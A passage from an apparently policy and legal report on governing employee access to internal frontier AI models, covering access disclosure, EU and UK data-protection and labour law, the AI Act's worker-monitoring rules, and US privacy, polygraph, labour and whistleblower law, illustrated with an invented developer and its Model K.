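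If the European Commission then asked about access controls, the company might have to produce the register entry, the log of the two sessions and an explanation of why the account stayed open. A code number could replace the contractor's name in all of these. If the mistake happened during a federal review, the reported logs would presumably show it, but nobody outside the process knows whether the company would have to tell the reviewers. Export law might also matter if the contractor were a foreign person.

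If the company decides it has nothing to report, it should still record why and when it learned each fact. If the police call months later, investigators will want to know whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

### Whether to publish who has access

Reports that only officials can read don't help employees, customers or researchers who want to know how closely a company guards its models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose roughly how many employees can access internally used models, how senior they are and what restrictions apply at each level. It calls for a report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The proposal also covers models already on sale if staff use them for sensitive work such as training new models.

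The case for disclosure is that outsiders need such figures to judge the risk from insiders and to tell whether a few executives control a powerful model. A model that only five people can use is hard to steal, but those five can easily misuse it without anyone noticing, which complicates the usual assumption that a shorter list is safer. Publishing the figures also lets people check the company's later conduct against them, and may encourage competitors to improve their own controls.

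The main objection to giving details is that they help an attacker. A foreign intelligence service can already learn from a small headcount how few people it has to find, and publishing their seniority would narrow the search further. Charnock and colleagues accept that details about which employees have access are sensitive. They suggest a general summary for the public and fuller information for regulators and trusted outside experts.

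They also acknowledge that publication could make companies less honest with themselves. A company that must publish its weaknesses has a reason not to look for them, and one with poor controls could defend itself by pointing to a competitor with worse ones. Confidential review avoids some of this. In one of their examples, David Rein of METR, which evaluates models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. He needed access to the systems for this, and a published headcount would not have helped him much.

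The figures would also be hard to verify. An outsider can't count the accounts on a company's servers, and Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks. But in California, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that claimed 50 users when its register listed 300 would therefore be taking a legal risk, and its own employees might notice the difference. The rule may also make a cautious company reluctant to publish any number.

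The objection about attackers is strong for small groups but weak for large ones. A spy would learn almost nothing new from an announcement that "more than 1,000" employees can prompt Model K, but could find the job titles of the people who can read its weights very useful. A company could publish rounded figures for the large groups and give figures for the small ones only to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues don't treat access figures as urgent. The four disclosures they pick as offering the most benefit for the least burden and risk are the behaviours a company monitors, the gap between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and how much of the training process human experts review.

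## Limits set by European privacy and labour law

A company that keeps a detailed register and log to protect a model also builds a file on each person who uses the model. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs such files. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and an American AI developer must follow it for employees in its European offices. The law still applies if the company replaces names with code numbers, as long as it can match the numbers to people. The United Kingdom kept a similar law, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU.

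No frontier AI company appears to have published how it applies either law to records of its own staff, so this section again uses the invented company that trains Model K. Suppose 150 of its employees work in Munich and 60 in London.

### Lawful basis and consent

Before recording anything about its staff, a company needs one of six grounds that the GDPR calls lawful bases. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how each one works for employers. It doesn't bind EU regulators, but the grounds in the EU are nearly the same.

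An employee's consent to monitoring counts only if she can refuse without suffering for it. Ana Ferreira, the biologist who tests Model K, would lose her access, and perhaps her contract, if she refused to let the company log what she does, so her consent would not count. The company may ask her to sign its rules of use, but it must not treat the signature as consent to monitoring. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office accepts consent to a fingerprint login if people who decline can use a PIN at no disadvantage. An AI company could likewise offer a hardware key to employees who decline a fingerprint login.

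Legal obligation is another ground, but the company has to identify the provision that creates the obligation. The AI Act's general duty to protect advanced models doesn't mention a list of users, and the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. An American order doesn't count, because Article 6(3) of the GDPR requires the obligation to come from EU law or the law of a member state. A company that recorded its Munich staff's nationalities in case of another order like the one of June 2026 would therefore need a different ground.

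The most suitable legal ground for recording access is usually legitimate interests. The company must have a genuine interest, the recording must be necessary for it, and the employees' own interests must not outweigh it. What monitoring employees expect depends on their job. In the ICO's example, a miner would expect to wear a tracking device underground, but an office worker wouldn't expect one at a desk. An engineer who can copy a model's weights can likewise expect closer monitoring than a colleague who uses the standard version to tidy up code. The company should therefore assess each access tier separately and record the result.

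### Purpose, necessity and notice

Under the GDPR, a company may not collect personal data just because it might be useful. It can easily justify recording each person's name, account, access tier, reason for access and dates, since the register wouldn't work without them, but it can't justify recording a home address. For logs, the ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* advises that employers will struggle to justify reading messages if data about the traffic would be enough. This favours logging events over logging content. The company may use the events to narrow its search, then read the prompts of the few accounts that remain.

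The same guidance describes an employer that records when staff enter and leave a server room, so that it can see who was there if something is stolen. The employer doesn't use these times to judge anyone's performance. An AI company will be tempted to judge performance this way, because the log of an internal model shows which engineers use it most and how late they work. The company may use the log to investigate a theft, but it must keep the log from managers who write appraisals unless it can separately justify using it for appraisals.

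The ICO warns that a customer's demand alone doesn't justify a supplier monitoring its workers. If the hypothetical company's contract requires a supplier to share login records, the supplier still has to decide for itself whether sharing them is necessary, and tell its staff.

The company must tell employees about the monitoring before it starts. The notice has to explain what the company records and why, its lawful basis, who receives the data, how long the company keeps it and what rights employees have. The company can explain all this without describing the model, so a project's secrecy does not justify a vague notice.

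### Retention and the Amazon fine

The GDPR doesn't set a maximum period for keeping records, but a company has to show why it needs each kind of record for as long as it keeps it. Amazon's French warehouse company failed to show this for the data from its workers' handheld scanners and the statistics it calculated from every scan. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, fined it €32 million on 27 December 2023, as CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes. CNIL objected to an indicator that flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and to two others that measured pauses of one to ten minutes and of ten minutes or more. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data and statistics on every worker for 31 days, and that until April 2020 it had not made sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy.

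On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the court found the three indicators lawful but agreed that Amazon should not have kept them all for 31 days for various purposes. PPC Land reports that Amazon had not shown why tasks such as coaching, planning and appraisal needed the full period, and that the court called this serious negligence.

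An AI company may be able to justify keeping prompts for 90 days. Although 31 days was too long for Amazon, the court did not set a general limit, and a theft of weights may come to light much later than a stocking error in a warehouse. But the company cannot keep all its records for the same long period. A schedule like the following would be easier to defend, although the periods are hypothetical and no regulator has approved them.

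| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry | Five years after access ends | A backdoor or theft may surface late |
| Events: weights and helpful-only version | Three years | Same reason, for the most dangerous access |
| Events: standard version | One year | Tracing shared accounts and expired access |
| Prompts and answers: helpful-only version | 90 days, or until an open investigation ends | Distinguishing permitted tests from misuse |
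| Prompts and answers: standard version | Not kept, unless an alert flags them | Events are normally enough |
| Alerts that a reviewer has dismissed | 90 days | Spotting repeated alerts |

### Access requests, impact assessments and breaches

An employee can ask for a copy of the data about her, and the company normally has a month to answer. Ferreira could get her register entry, her logged requests and any alerts on her account. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank's logs, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can learn when and why staff consulted his data, but generally not who they were. Ferreira could therefore find out when reviewers opened her prompts. The company may black out trade secrets and other people's details, and could probably withhold a dangerous answer from the model, but it can't refuse the whole request for those reasons. It also has to be able to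 find one person's records, which may be difficult in a system built only to search for attacks.

If the company relies on legitimate interests, an employee can object to the monitoring for reasons specific to her situation. The company may continue if it has compelling grounds, which it usually would for monitoring access to model weights. She should also be able to challenge mistakes, such as those caused by a computer resetting to the wrong time zone, an example the ICO gives, or an alert that blames her for something her AI agent did on its own.

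An *impact assessment* is a written study of the risks that monitoring poses to people and how to reduce them. The GDPR requires one before any processing likely to pose a high risk, and the ICO requires one before an employer monitors emails and messages. Stored prompts are similar enough to emails and messages that an AI company should assume it needs one. The company should ask staff for their views while the plans can still change. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts monitoring. An assessment written for an event log wouldn't cover a risk score the security team added six months later.

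If someone steals the register itself, the company must tell the privacy regulator within 72 hours of learning of the theft, including weekends, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company would almost certainly also have to warn the people on the list, since spies could target them, but it may not have to warn them if it encrypted the register and the thief has no key.

Some of these rules may be loosened. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a European Commission proposal to extend the 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and focus on higher-risk breaches. The theft of a register would presumably still count as higher-risk. According to Mondaq, the proposal would also limit abusive access requests. Negotiations were continuing in May 2026, when the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026)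 presented another compromise text.

British law has already changed, and all the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are in force, according to Boys & Maughan's *ICO Updates Guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The act created a lawful basis called "recognised legitimate interest", on which the ICO published guidance in March 2026, as Parker reports. This basis covers purposes such as preventing crime and protecting national security, and an employer that relies on it doesn't have to weigh its employees' interests against its own. The London office could use it to investigate a suspected theft of weights. The basis is less suited to routine logging of all 60 people, because the monitoring must still be necessary for the listed purpose. The ICO's guidance on methods of monitoring is marked as under review because of the act.

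### The Bărbulescu test

Human rights law also limits monitoring at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had asked an employee to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. It monitored the account and dismissed him for breaking its rule against personal use of the company's internet. The European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated his right to private life and correspondence, according to SCL's *Employee Monitoring* (2017). It found that the Romanian courts had failed to weigh his privacy properly against the company's interests, but it did not forbid employers to monitor messages. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states rather than companies, but national courts have to apply this balancing test when an employee challenges an employer.

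Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) lists the factors from paragraph 121 of the judgment. A court asks whether the employer told the employee about the monitoring. This notice must be clear and given in advance, according to a question-and-answer paper from the European Court of Human Rights (2020). The court also looks at the extent of the monitoring, including how long it lasted, how many people saw the results, and whether the employer read messages or only recorded that they were sent. The employer needs legitimate reasons for monitoring, and stronger ones for reading content. The court also considers whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what happened to the employee as a result of the monitoring, and what safeguards there were, especially against reading messages without warning.

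The table applies these factors to three things an AI company might do.

| Factor | Logging access events | Keeping prompts | Scoring employees for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | List the fields and the purpose | Explain who may read the text, and when | Explain what goes into the score and how managers use it |
| Extent | Times, accounts and permissions | Everything typed, perhaps including health or family matters | Many sources combined into a judgement about a person |
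| Reasons | Tracing theft and expired access | Strong for a helpful-only version, weaker for a standard one | Needs a specific threat, not general distrust |
| Less intrusive method | Hard to find | Log events and keep text only after an alert | Flag particular acts, such as a large copy |
| Consequences | Usually a corrected or suspended permission | Possible discipline, so staff need a chance to explain | Lost projects or promotions, perhaps without the employee knowing why |
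| Safeguards | Few readers; no use in appraisals | Encryption, two approvals and a deletion date | Human review, a right to challenge and checks for error |

Event logging should pass this test. A company can also defend keeping the prompts of the 50 people who use the helpful-only version, because their requests are the most dangerous and they know their work is sensitive. Keeping every prompt from all 1,350 users of Model K would be much harder to justify, because people who use a model all day will eventually ask it about an illness or a divorce. Forbidding personal use wouldn't solve this problem, since the ICO advises that even a ban doesn't entirely justify reading personal messages.

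Risk scores are the hardest to defend. A company can get most of the same protection from alerts about specific acts, and an employee can more easily answer an accusation that she copied a file on Tuesday than a risk score of 71.

### Monitoring in secret

Sometimes an employer can't warn a suspect without losing the evidence. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a supermarket whose monthly losses had grown to more than €24,000. Its manager installed visible cameras, which the staff knew about, and hidden ones aimed at the tills. Within ten days the hidden cameras had filmed thefts, and the company dismissed the workers involved. The court ruled by 14 votes to three that their privacy had not been violated, according to *EIT* (Asianajajaliitto, 2019), a notice from the Finnish Bar Association.

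Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees' Privacy* (2019) points to the "weighty justification" for the cameras and to the workers' failure to use their remedies under Spanish data protection law. The justification was a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct together with the size of the losses, and a slight suspicion would not have been enough.

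Copying a frontier model's weights is at least as serious as stealing from a supermarket, but the company still needs facts that point to someone. An alert from monitoring software is rarely enough, because most are false alarms. A large transfer from an engineer's account to an unknown device would be much better evidence.

The company could then secretly record what that account does with the weights for ten days, but it must not secretly store the prompts of all 150 people in Munich in the hope of finding a thief. The ICO adds that senior managers should authorise any covert monitoring and that the employer must complete an impact assessment first. It also says the employer should destroy unrelated information unless it reveals something no employer could reasonably ignore.

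### Works councils in Germany

Employees in a German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts interpret "designed to" as "capable of", so the rule covers a login system that records names and times, whatever the employer intends. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's request to stop a company's staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did there. An access log for an internal model would show the employer who used it and when, so it would need the council's agreement.

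If the company and the council can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council therefore can't block monitoring forever, but it can go to court to stop a system that the company switched on without the council's agreement. Negotiating separately over each new version of a model would be unworkable when versions change every few weeks. A general agreement could settle which fields are recorded for all models, who can read them, how long they are kept and how they may be used, and require new talks only when the company adds something like prompt storage or risk scores. It should also settle how the company may start a secret investigation, because the council's rights apply to hidden monitoring too. Senior executives and most of a vendor's employees fall outside the council's authority, so the company needs separate rules for them.

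Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limit what national law and works agreements can permit. In 2020 the German state of Hesse allowed pupils to follow lessons by live video if the pupils consented, but did not require the teachers' consent. In the resulting case, C-34/21, the court held that the GDPR applied to the broadcasts, and that a special national rule on employees' data must contain specific protections for employees instead of repeating the GDPR's general conditions (CJEU, *Live streaming by videoconference of classes in state school education*, 2023). According to Foitzick, in *CJEU declares parts of Germany´s BDSG invalid*, this puts in doubt section 26 of Germany's federal data protection act, which many employers had cited as their ground for keeping data about staff. The Munich office would be safer relying directly on legitimate interests under the GDPR.

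The later ruling, C-65/23, arose after a German company tested the personnel software Workday under an agreement with its works council. An employee claimed compensation for how the company had handled his data. On 19 December 2024 the court decided that such agreements must comply with the GDPR's general principles and its rules on lawful basis, and that judges can review them fully, according to LexBlog. German labour courts had previously allowed employers and works councils some flexibility, according to CMS's *European Court of Justice*. Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 in May 2025. A works council's agreement is therefore necessary, but it doesn't prove that a company needs to keep prompts for a year.

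### Background checks and criminal records

The EU Code calls for background checks on people who can access unreleased weights. Under Article 10 of the GDPR, however, a company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The Code isn't a law, so signing it doesn't give a company that authorisation.

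Rules on background checks differ from country to country. In Germany, an employer may ask only about convictions that are relevant to the job. For an engineer who will have access to model weights, this includes a conviction for selling trade secrets but not one for drink-driving. If the company uses a questionnaire, the works council must approve the questions. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 lists the conditions under which employers can process criminal records, and a basic check reveals only "unspent" convictions, those whose rehabilitation period hasn't ended. A developer that runs one extensive check on all its staff worldwide would have to change it for Germany and the UK. It may still verify identity, qualifications and references in both countries if the job requires it.

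Article 10 also affects what the company writes in the register. Under the ICO's guidance, its protection covers suspicions and allegations of crime, so a note such as "suspected of stealing weights" would need its own legal justification. The company can write "suspended pending review" instead, which is enough to control access. The details belong in a separate investigation file that few people can open.

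### AI that monitors workers

The AI Act adds rules for software that analyses staff records. Its Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or performance. A tool that scores employees by how likely they are to steal model weights would fit this description. A fixed rule, such as an alert whenever someone copies more than one gigabyte, probably isn't an AI system. OpenAI's monitors on Astra are harder to classify, because they could become a system for monitoring workers if a company used their findings about a model to judge the employees who had started it.

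Before using a high-risk system, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee the system. An AI company that builds such a system for its own use also counts as its provider and has heavier duties on risk management, data quality, accuracy and documentation. The AI Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, such as one that gives each person a risk score.

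These duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Legance's *What’s at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 7 May to a later timetable that covers systems used in employment. According to the National Law Review, the change entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

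Two bans in the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025. An employer may not use AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A system that detected nervousness in the voices of people with access to model weights would be hard to present as a safety measure. The act also bans AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. This ban mainly concerns policing and may not apply to an ordinary employer, but it is another reason to base alerts on what someone has done.

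The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally forbids decisions made solely by computer if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Pausing an account for an hour until a person checks it is probably not significant enough, but removing an engineer from a project for months could be. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. A manager who approved every suspension that a risk score recommended would therefore not be much of a safeguard. The 2025 act changed the British rules on such decisions, and Inside Privacy reports that the ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance about them on 31 March 2026.

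### Searching the logs for a whistleblower

Suppose an employee in Munich tells the EU's AI Office that their employer has hidden a dangerous test result. The access log shows that only six people opened the file containing the result that month, so the company could probably identify the employee within a day.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers, including contractors, who report breaches of EU law in certain fields and have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. The AI Act extended this protection to breaches of the act itself from 2 August 2026. Workers can go to the authorities without first reporting inside the company. Under Article 16 of the directive, only authorised staff who handle reports may know who made one, unless the reporter explicitly agrees or a legal investigation requires disclosure. The same protection covers any information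 from which someone could deduce the reporter's identity, which could easily include a log extract with six names. If the employee had used the company's internal channel, the staff handling her report would have to be careful even about asking the security team who had opened the file, because the request itself could reveal her identity.

Article 16 restricts disclosure but doesn't expressly forbid an employer that learns of an outside report from searching its own logs for the source. Other rules make such a search risky. A company that told staff it kept the log to trace thefts can't freely use it to identify someone who went to a regulator. If it then dismisses or demotes her, and she shows that she made a protected report, the directive presumes retaliation unless the company proves it had another reason. Member states must also penalise retaliation and attempts to hinder reporting.

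The company may still investigate a real theft when one of the suspects is an employee who has also made a report. Before anyone opens the log, the company should write down what it suspects and which records it needs, and have someone outside that employee's management chain approve the search. This record would later help show that the company was looking for stolen weights rather than targeting that employee.

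Content logs are also a problem if an employee asks Model K to help her write the complaint, because the log would then contain both the text and her account number. The ICO suggests that employers consider which communications they won't monitor, such as emails to union representatives. An AI company should likewise exclude its reporting channel from monitoring, and warn staff not to draft reports with a model that stores their prompts.

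## Limits set by American privacy, labour and whistleblower law

American employers need much less justification than German ones to log what their staff do. Federal law doesn't require them to prove that monitoring is necessary, and they don't need a works council's agreement. The limits on how they use the logs are firmer. An employer can identify an employee who warned the authorities about a danger as easily as it can identify a thief, but American law treats the two very differently.

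### Consent and the service-provider exception

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to intercept other people's communications. Interception means acquiring the contents of a communication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012) explains. The ban barely affects an event log that records only which account sent a request and when, because the log omits the contents. The statute also lets a provider record that a communication began or ended, to protect itself or its users from unlawful or abusive use (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023).

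A log of prompts and answers does capture contents, but a company can rely on two exceptions. The first is the prior consent of one party, which is enough unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A company that runs its own model can argue that it is a party, because the request goes to its server. It would not need this argument if Ferreira had signed rules that mention recording, though that signature would not count as consent under the GDPR.

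The second exception covers companies that provide a communication service. Their staff may intercept messages in the normal course of their work when this is necessary to run the service or to protect "the rights or property of the provider". Protecting model weights from theft fits this wording well. The act's ban on random monitoring applies only to companies that offer voice services to the public.

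A related law forbids breaking into stored messages but exempts anything the service provider has authorised, according to FindLaw's *Unlawful access to stored communications*. A company can therefore usually read old prompts on its own server. Mondaq's *US Court Affirms Employers' Right to Read Employees' Email* describes *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), in which a federal appeals court upheld an insurer's search of an agent's email. The company said it suspected Fraser of disloyalty. Fraser said it had ended his contract because he complained to Pennsylvania's attorney general about its practices. That allegation could not help him under privacy law, because the exemption depends on who ran the server, not on why the company searched it.

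State law can be stricter. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording, so a company with staff there has another reason to announce what it logs.

### Notice in three states

New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required*, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026) and the Delaware Code's *Employment Practices*.

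| State | What the notice covers | How the employer gives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Any phone call, email, transmission or internet use may be monitored at any time by any lawful means | In writing on hiring, with the employee's acknowledgement, and on a posted notice | $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offence |
| Connecticut | Types of monitoring and the specific locations on the premises | On a posted notice, including at the monitored location; new employees also get a written statement before they start | The same amounts |
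| Delaware | Monitoring of phone, email and internet use | Once, with the employee's acknowledgement, or on every day the employee uses the service | $100 for each violation |

These laws don't mention AI models, but a prompt sent over a company network probably counts as an electronic transmission or internet use. New York and Delaware exempt processes that manage the volume or type of traffic, don't target an individual, and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. An access log is meant to link requests to people, so a company would be unwise to rely on that exemption.

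Section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law prescribes wording for the electronic monitoring notice that new employees sign, but the wording is so broad that employees learn very little from it. A new engineer could sign the notice without learning, for example, that the company stores every prompt for 90 days or that 200 colleagues can read the stored prompts. The company should add those facts, even though the law doesn't require them.

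Connecticut's current electronic monitoring law took effect on 1 October 2026. It covers only information collected on the employer's premises, so it may not protect someone who prompts a model from home. An employer can also monitor without notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law or violating the employer's legal rights, and that monitoring may produce evidence. This exception would cover copying model weights, and might cover a leak to a journalist if the employee had signed a confidentiality agreement. Employers must give new employees a plain-language statement of which activities the company prohibits and may monitor without warning. Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) notes that an employer need not disclose the exact location of monitoring if it has reasonable grounds to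 monitor for security and employee safety.

The penalties would be minor for a frontier developer. If a Delaware employer failed to notify 40 people and a court counted each as one violation, it would owe $4,000. An acknowledged notice is more useful to the company as evidence of consent under federal law than as a way to avoid these penalties.

### What California adds

California's Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees, job applicants and contractors since January 2023. A covered company must tell them what personal data it collects, why, and how long it will keep the data. They can ask the company for a copy, for corrections or for deletion, although it can refuse to delete what it needs for security. It normally has 45 days to answer. The company may collect and keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, a milder test than the European one.

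The act treats citizenship and immigration status as sensitive information, along with fingerprints used to identify someone. The export-status field in an access register therefore needs more care than the access-tier field. A company that used export status to decide promotions would struggle to describe that as a security use.

Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025) reports that California's privacy agency has finalised rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. A company must assess the privacy risk of certain uses of personal data, including automated profiling of its workers. From 1 January 2027, further duties apply when software replaces or substantially replaces a person in important decisions, such as suspending or dismissing an employee. The company must explain the system beforehand and,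 in most cases, offer a way to opt out or appeal to a human.

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, forbids an employer to discipline or dismiss someone by relying solely on an automated system. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on such decisions in 2025. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, it can't use the result unless a person corroborates it with the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

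If monitoring software gives an engineer a risk score of 71 and recommends dismissal, a manager who approves after glancing at the score has not corroborated the recommendation. Finding a logged copy of the weights, confirming that the engineer made it and asking her for an explanation would probably be enough. The employer must then tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software, and she can ask for a description of her data that the system used. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) adds that this description must hide other people's identities, which could be difficult if the score compares her with a team of six.

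SB 947 doesn't cover contractors, whom the vetoed bill would have included. It is also unclear whether removing someone's access to a model counts as discipline. Removing it for a day as a precaution probably doesn't, but a research engineer who loses the model for six months may lose much of her job. Sources differ on when the law takes effect. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) and the first of the two *National Law Review* articles give 1 July 2027, while the other gives 1 January.

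The law also bars employers from using an automated system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them. The ban would cover leak-detection software that looked for employees likely to contact a regulator and led to their removal from a project. From 1 January 2027, a separate law, AB 1883, forbids AI surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system. The scope of its safety exception is uncertain.

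### Fingerprints and lie detectors

OpenAI has reportedly put fingerprint scanners on some of its rooms. A company that did this in Illinois would need to follow the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before scanning anyone, it must explain in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data when it no longer needs it or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

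Employees can sue under Illinois's biometric privacy law without proving harm beyond the violation itself. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. If 50 data-centre staff scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days, the 25,000 scans could have cost up to $25 million for negligence alone. The legislature changed the law in August 2024 so that each person can recover only once for the same kind of scan, which reduces the figure to $50,000.

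A hardware key that stores the fingerprint on the key itself is safer. An Illinois appeals court decided in 2022 that Apple did not possess fingerprints stored on its customers' phones. That reasoning is less certain to apply to a key the employer owns, but the employer still has no central collection of fingerprints to lose.

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking staff to take a lie-detector test. An employer may request one when investigating a specific economic loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects that they were involved. The employer must explain that suspicion in writing before the test, may use only a polygraph, and can't dismiss the employee solely because of the result or a refusal.

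Under Labor Department rules, access alone doesn't create a reasonable suspicion, so a company can't give polygraph tests to all 24 people who can read Model K's weights just because their names are in the register. Unusual or unauthorised access can count as part of the evidence, as can being the only person with access. Delaware bars employers from requiring the tests as a condition of employment, even where federal law would allow them, with penalties of $1,000 to $5,000.

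### The right to organise

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay, hours or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. They can discuss these subjects with each other and with journalists. The law doesn't protect supervisors or independent contractors.

A company can keep an ordinary security log under this law, but the log becomes a problem if the company introduces it in response to organising or searches it to find out who is organising. A rule that bans employees from discussing "anything about Model K" is too broad, because it would stop a tester from complaining that the project keeps her at work until midnight. A rule against disclosing weights, outputs and test results is easier to defend, especially if it states that staff may discuss their working conditions.

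Google's dismissal of four employees in November 2019 shows how a dispute over access can become a labour dispute. Google said they had repeatedly broken its data security rules, including by systematically opening colleagues' material. The workers said Google was punishing them for organising. A year later the National Labor Relations Board issued a complaint alleging that Google had unlawfully spied on workers and dismissed two people. The complaint was only an accusation and didn't establish which account was right.

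The Board's position has changed several times since 2022. In October of that year, its general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed treating a company's monitoring as presumptively unlawful if, taken as a whole, it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. The Board never adopted the proposal, and her acting successor withdrew it in February 2025.

The Board's test for workplace rules comes from *Stericycle*, decided in August 2023. The Board's staff first ask whether an employee could reasonably read the rule as discouraging protected activity. If so, the employer has to show that the rule protects a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule would not. The decision also ended employers' automatic permission to require silence during open investigations. A company that tells witnesses in a leak inquiry not to discuss it now needs a reason specific to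 that inquiry, such as a risk that someone will destroy evidence.

*Stericycle* was still the standard in December 2025, when the Board regained a quorum after almost a year without one. The new majority was expected to prefer a test closer to the more permissive one from 2017. A confidentiality policy that satisfies *Stericycle* would almost certainly satisfy a looser test too, so a company that has one doesn't need to rewrite it each time the majority changes.

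### Three people behind one leak

Suppose a newspaper reports the results of a secret virology test on Model K. The register lists 50 people who could prompt the helpful-only version, and the log records nine accounts that opened the results file in the month before the article. With these records, the company can narrow the likely suspects from 1,900 employees and contractors to nine in an afternoon.

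Investigators can't tell from the log which of the nine was the source, or whether any of them was, since someone else may have seen the results on a colleague's screen. They also can't tell where the file went. One person may have sold it to a competitor, another may have spoken to the reporter, and a third may have sent it to California's attorney general. All three would leave the same record of opening the file. If investigators read all nine people's messages to find the newspaper's source, they may well discover the report to the attorney general.

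The recipient makes a large difference in law. The table shows the likely position of a California employee:

| Recipient | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| Competitor or foreign intelligence service | None, and disclosure may be a crime |
| Journalist | Little under whistleblower law; labour law may protect comments on working conditions |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Protects reports of legal violations, and some reports of catastrophic danger |
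| California's Office of Emergency Services | Protects reports of violations, but SB 53 doesn't list this office for dangers that break no law |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Protects reports of possible securities violations |
| EU AI Office | Not listed in SB 53; other protection is uncertain |
| Manager with authority over the employee | Protects the same violations and dangers as the attorney general |

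The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects employees and contractors from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A dangerous test result may not reveal any violation, so this immunity may not cover every warning that SB 53 protects.

### Who can report under SB 53

SB 53's employee protections apply to models that never reach the public. The definition of catastrophic risk in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* includes dangers from developing, storing or using a model, so an employee can report such a risk before the model is released.

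The law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, for example by telling the attorney general that the company's published safety framework is misleading. If nobody has broken the law, only "covered employees" are protected for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

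The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could cover much of a company's staff or only a few members of its safety team. An information security engineer might be covered because she arguably addresses the risk of stolen weights, but a product engineer who happens to see a dangerous answer probably isn't. A court may have to settle the question, so employees may have to decide whether to report without knowing if they are protected.

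SB 53 does not protect contractors. A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but the outcome is uncertain. In the invented company, 15 of the 50 people who can prompt the helpful-only version are contractors, so nearly a third of those who know most about its dangers would have no clear protection under SB 53. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, covering both contractors and dangers well short of a catastrophe.

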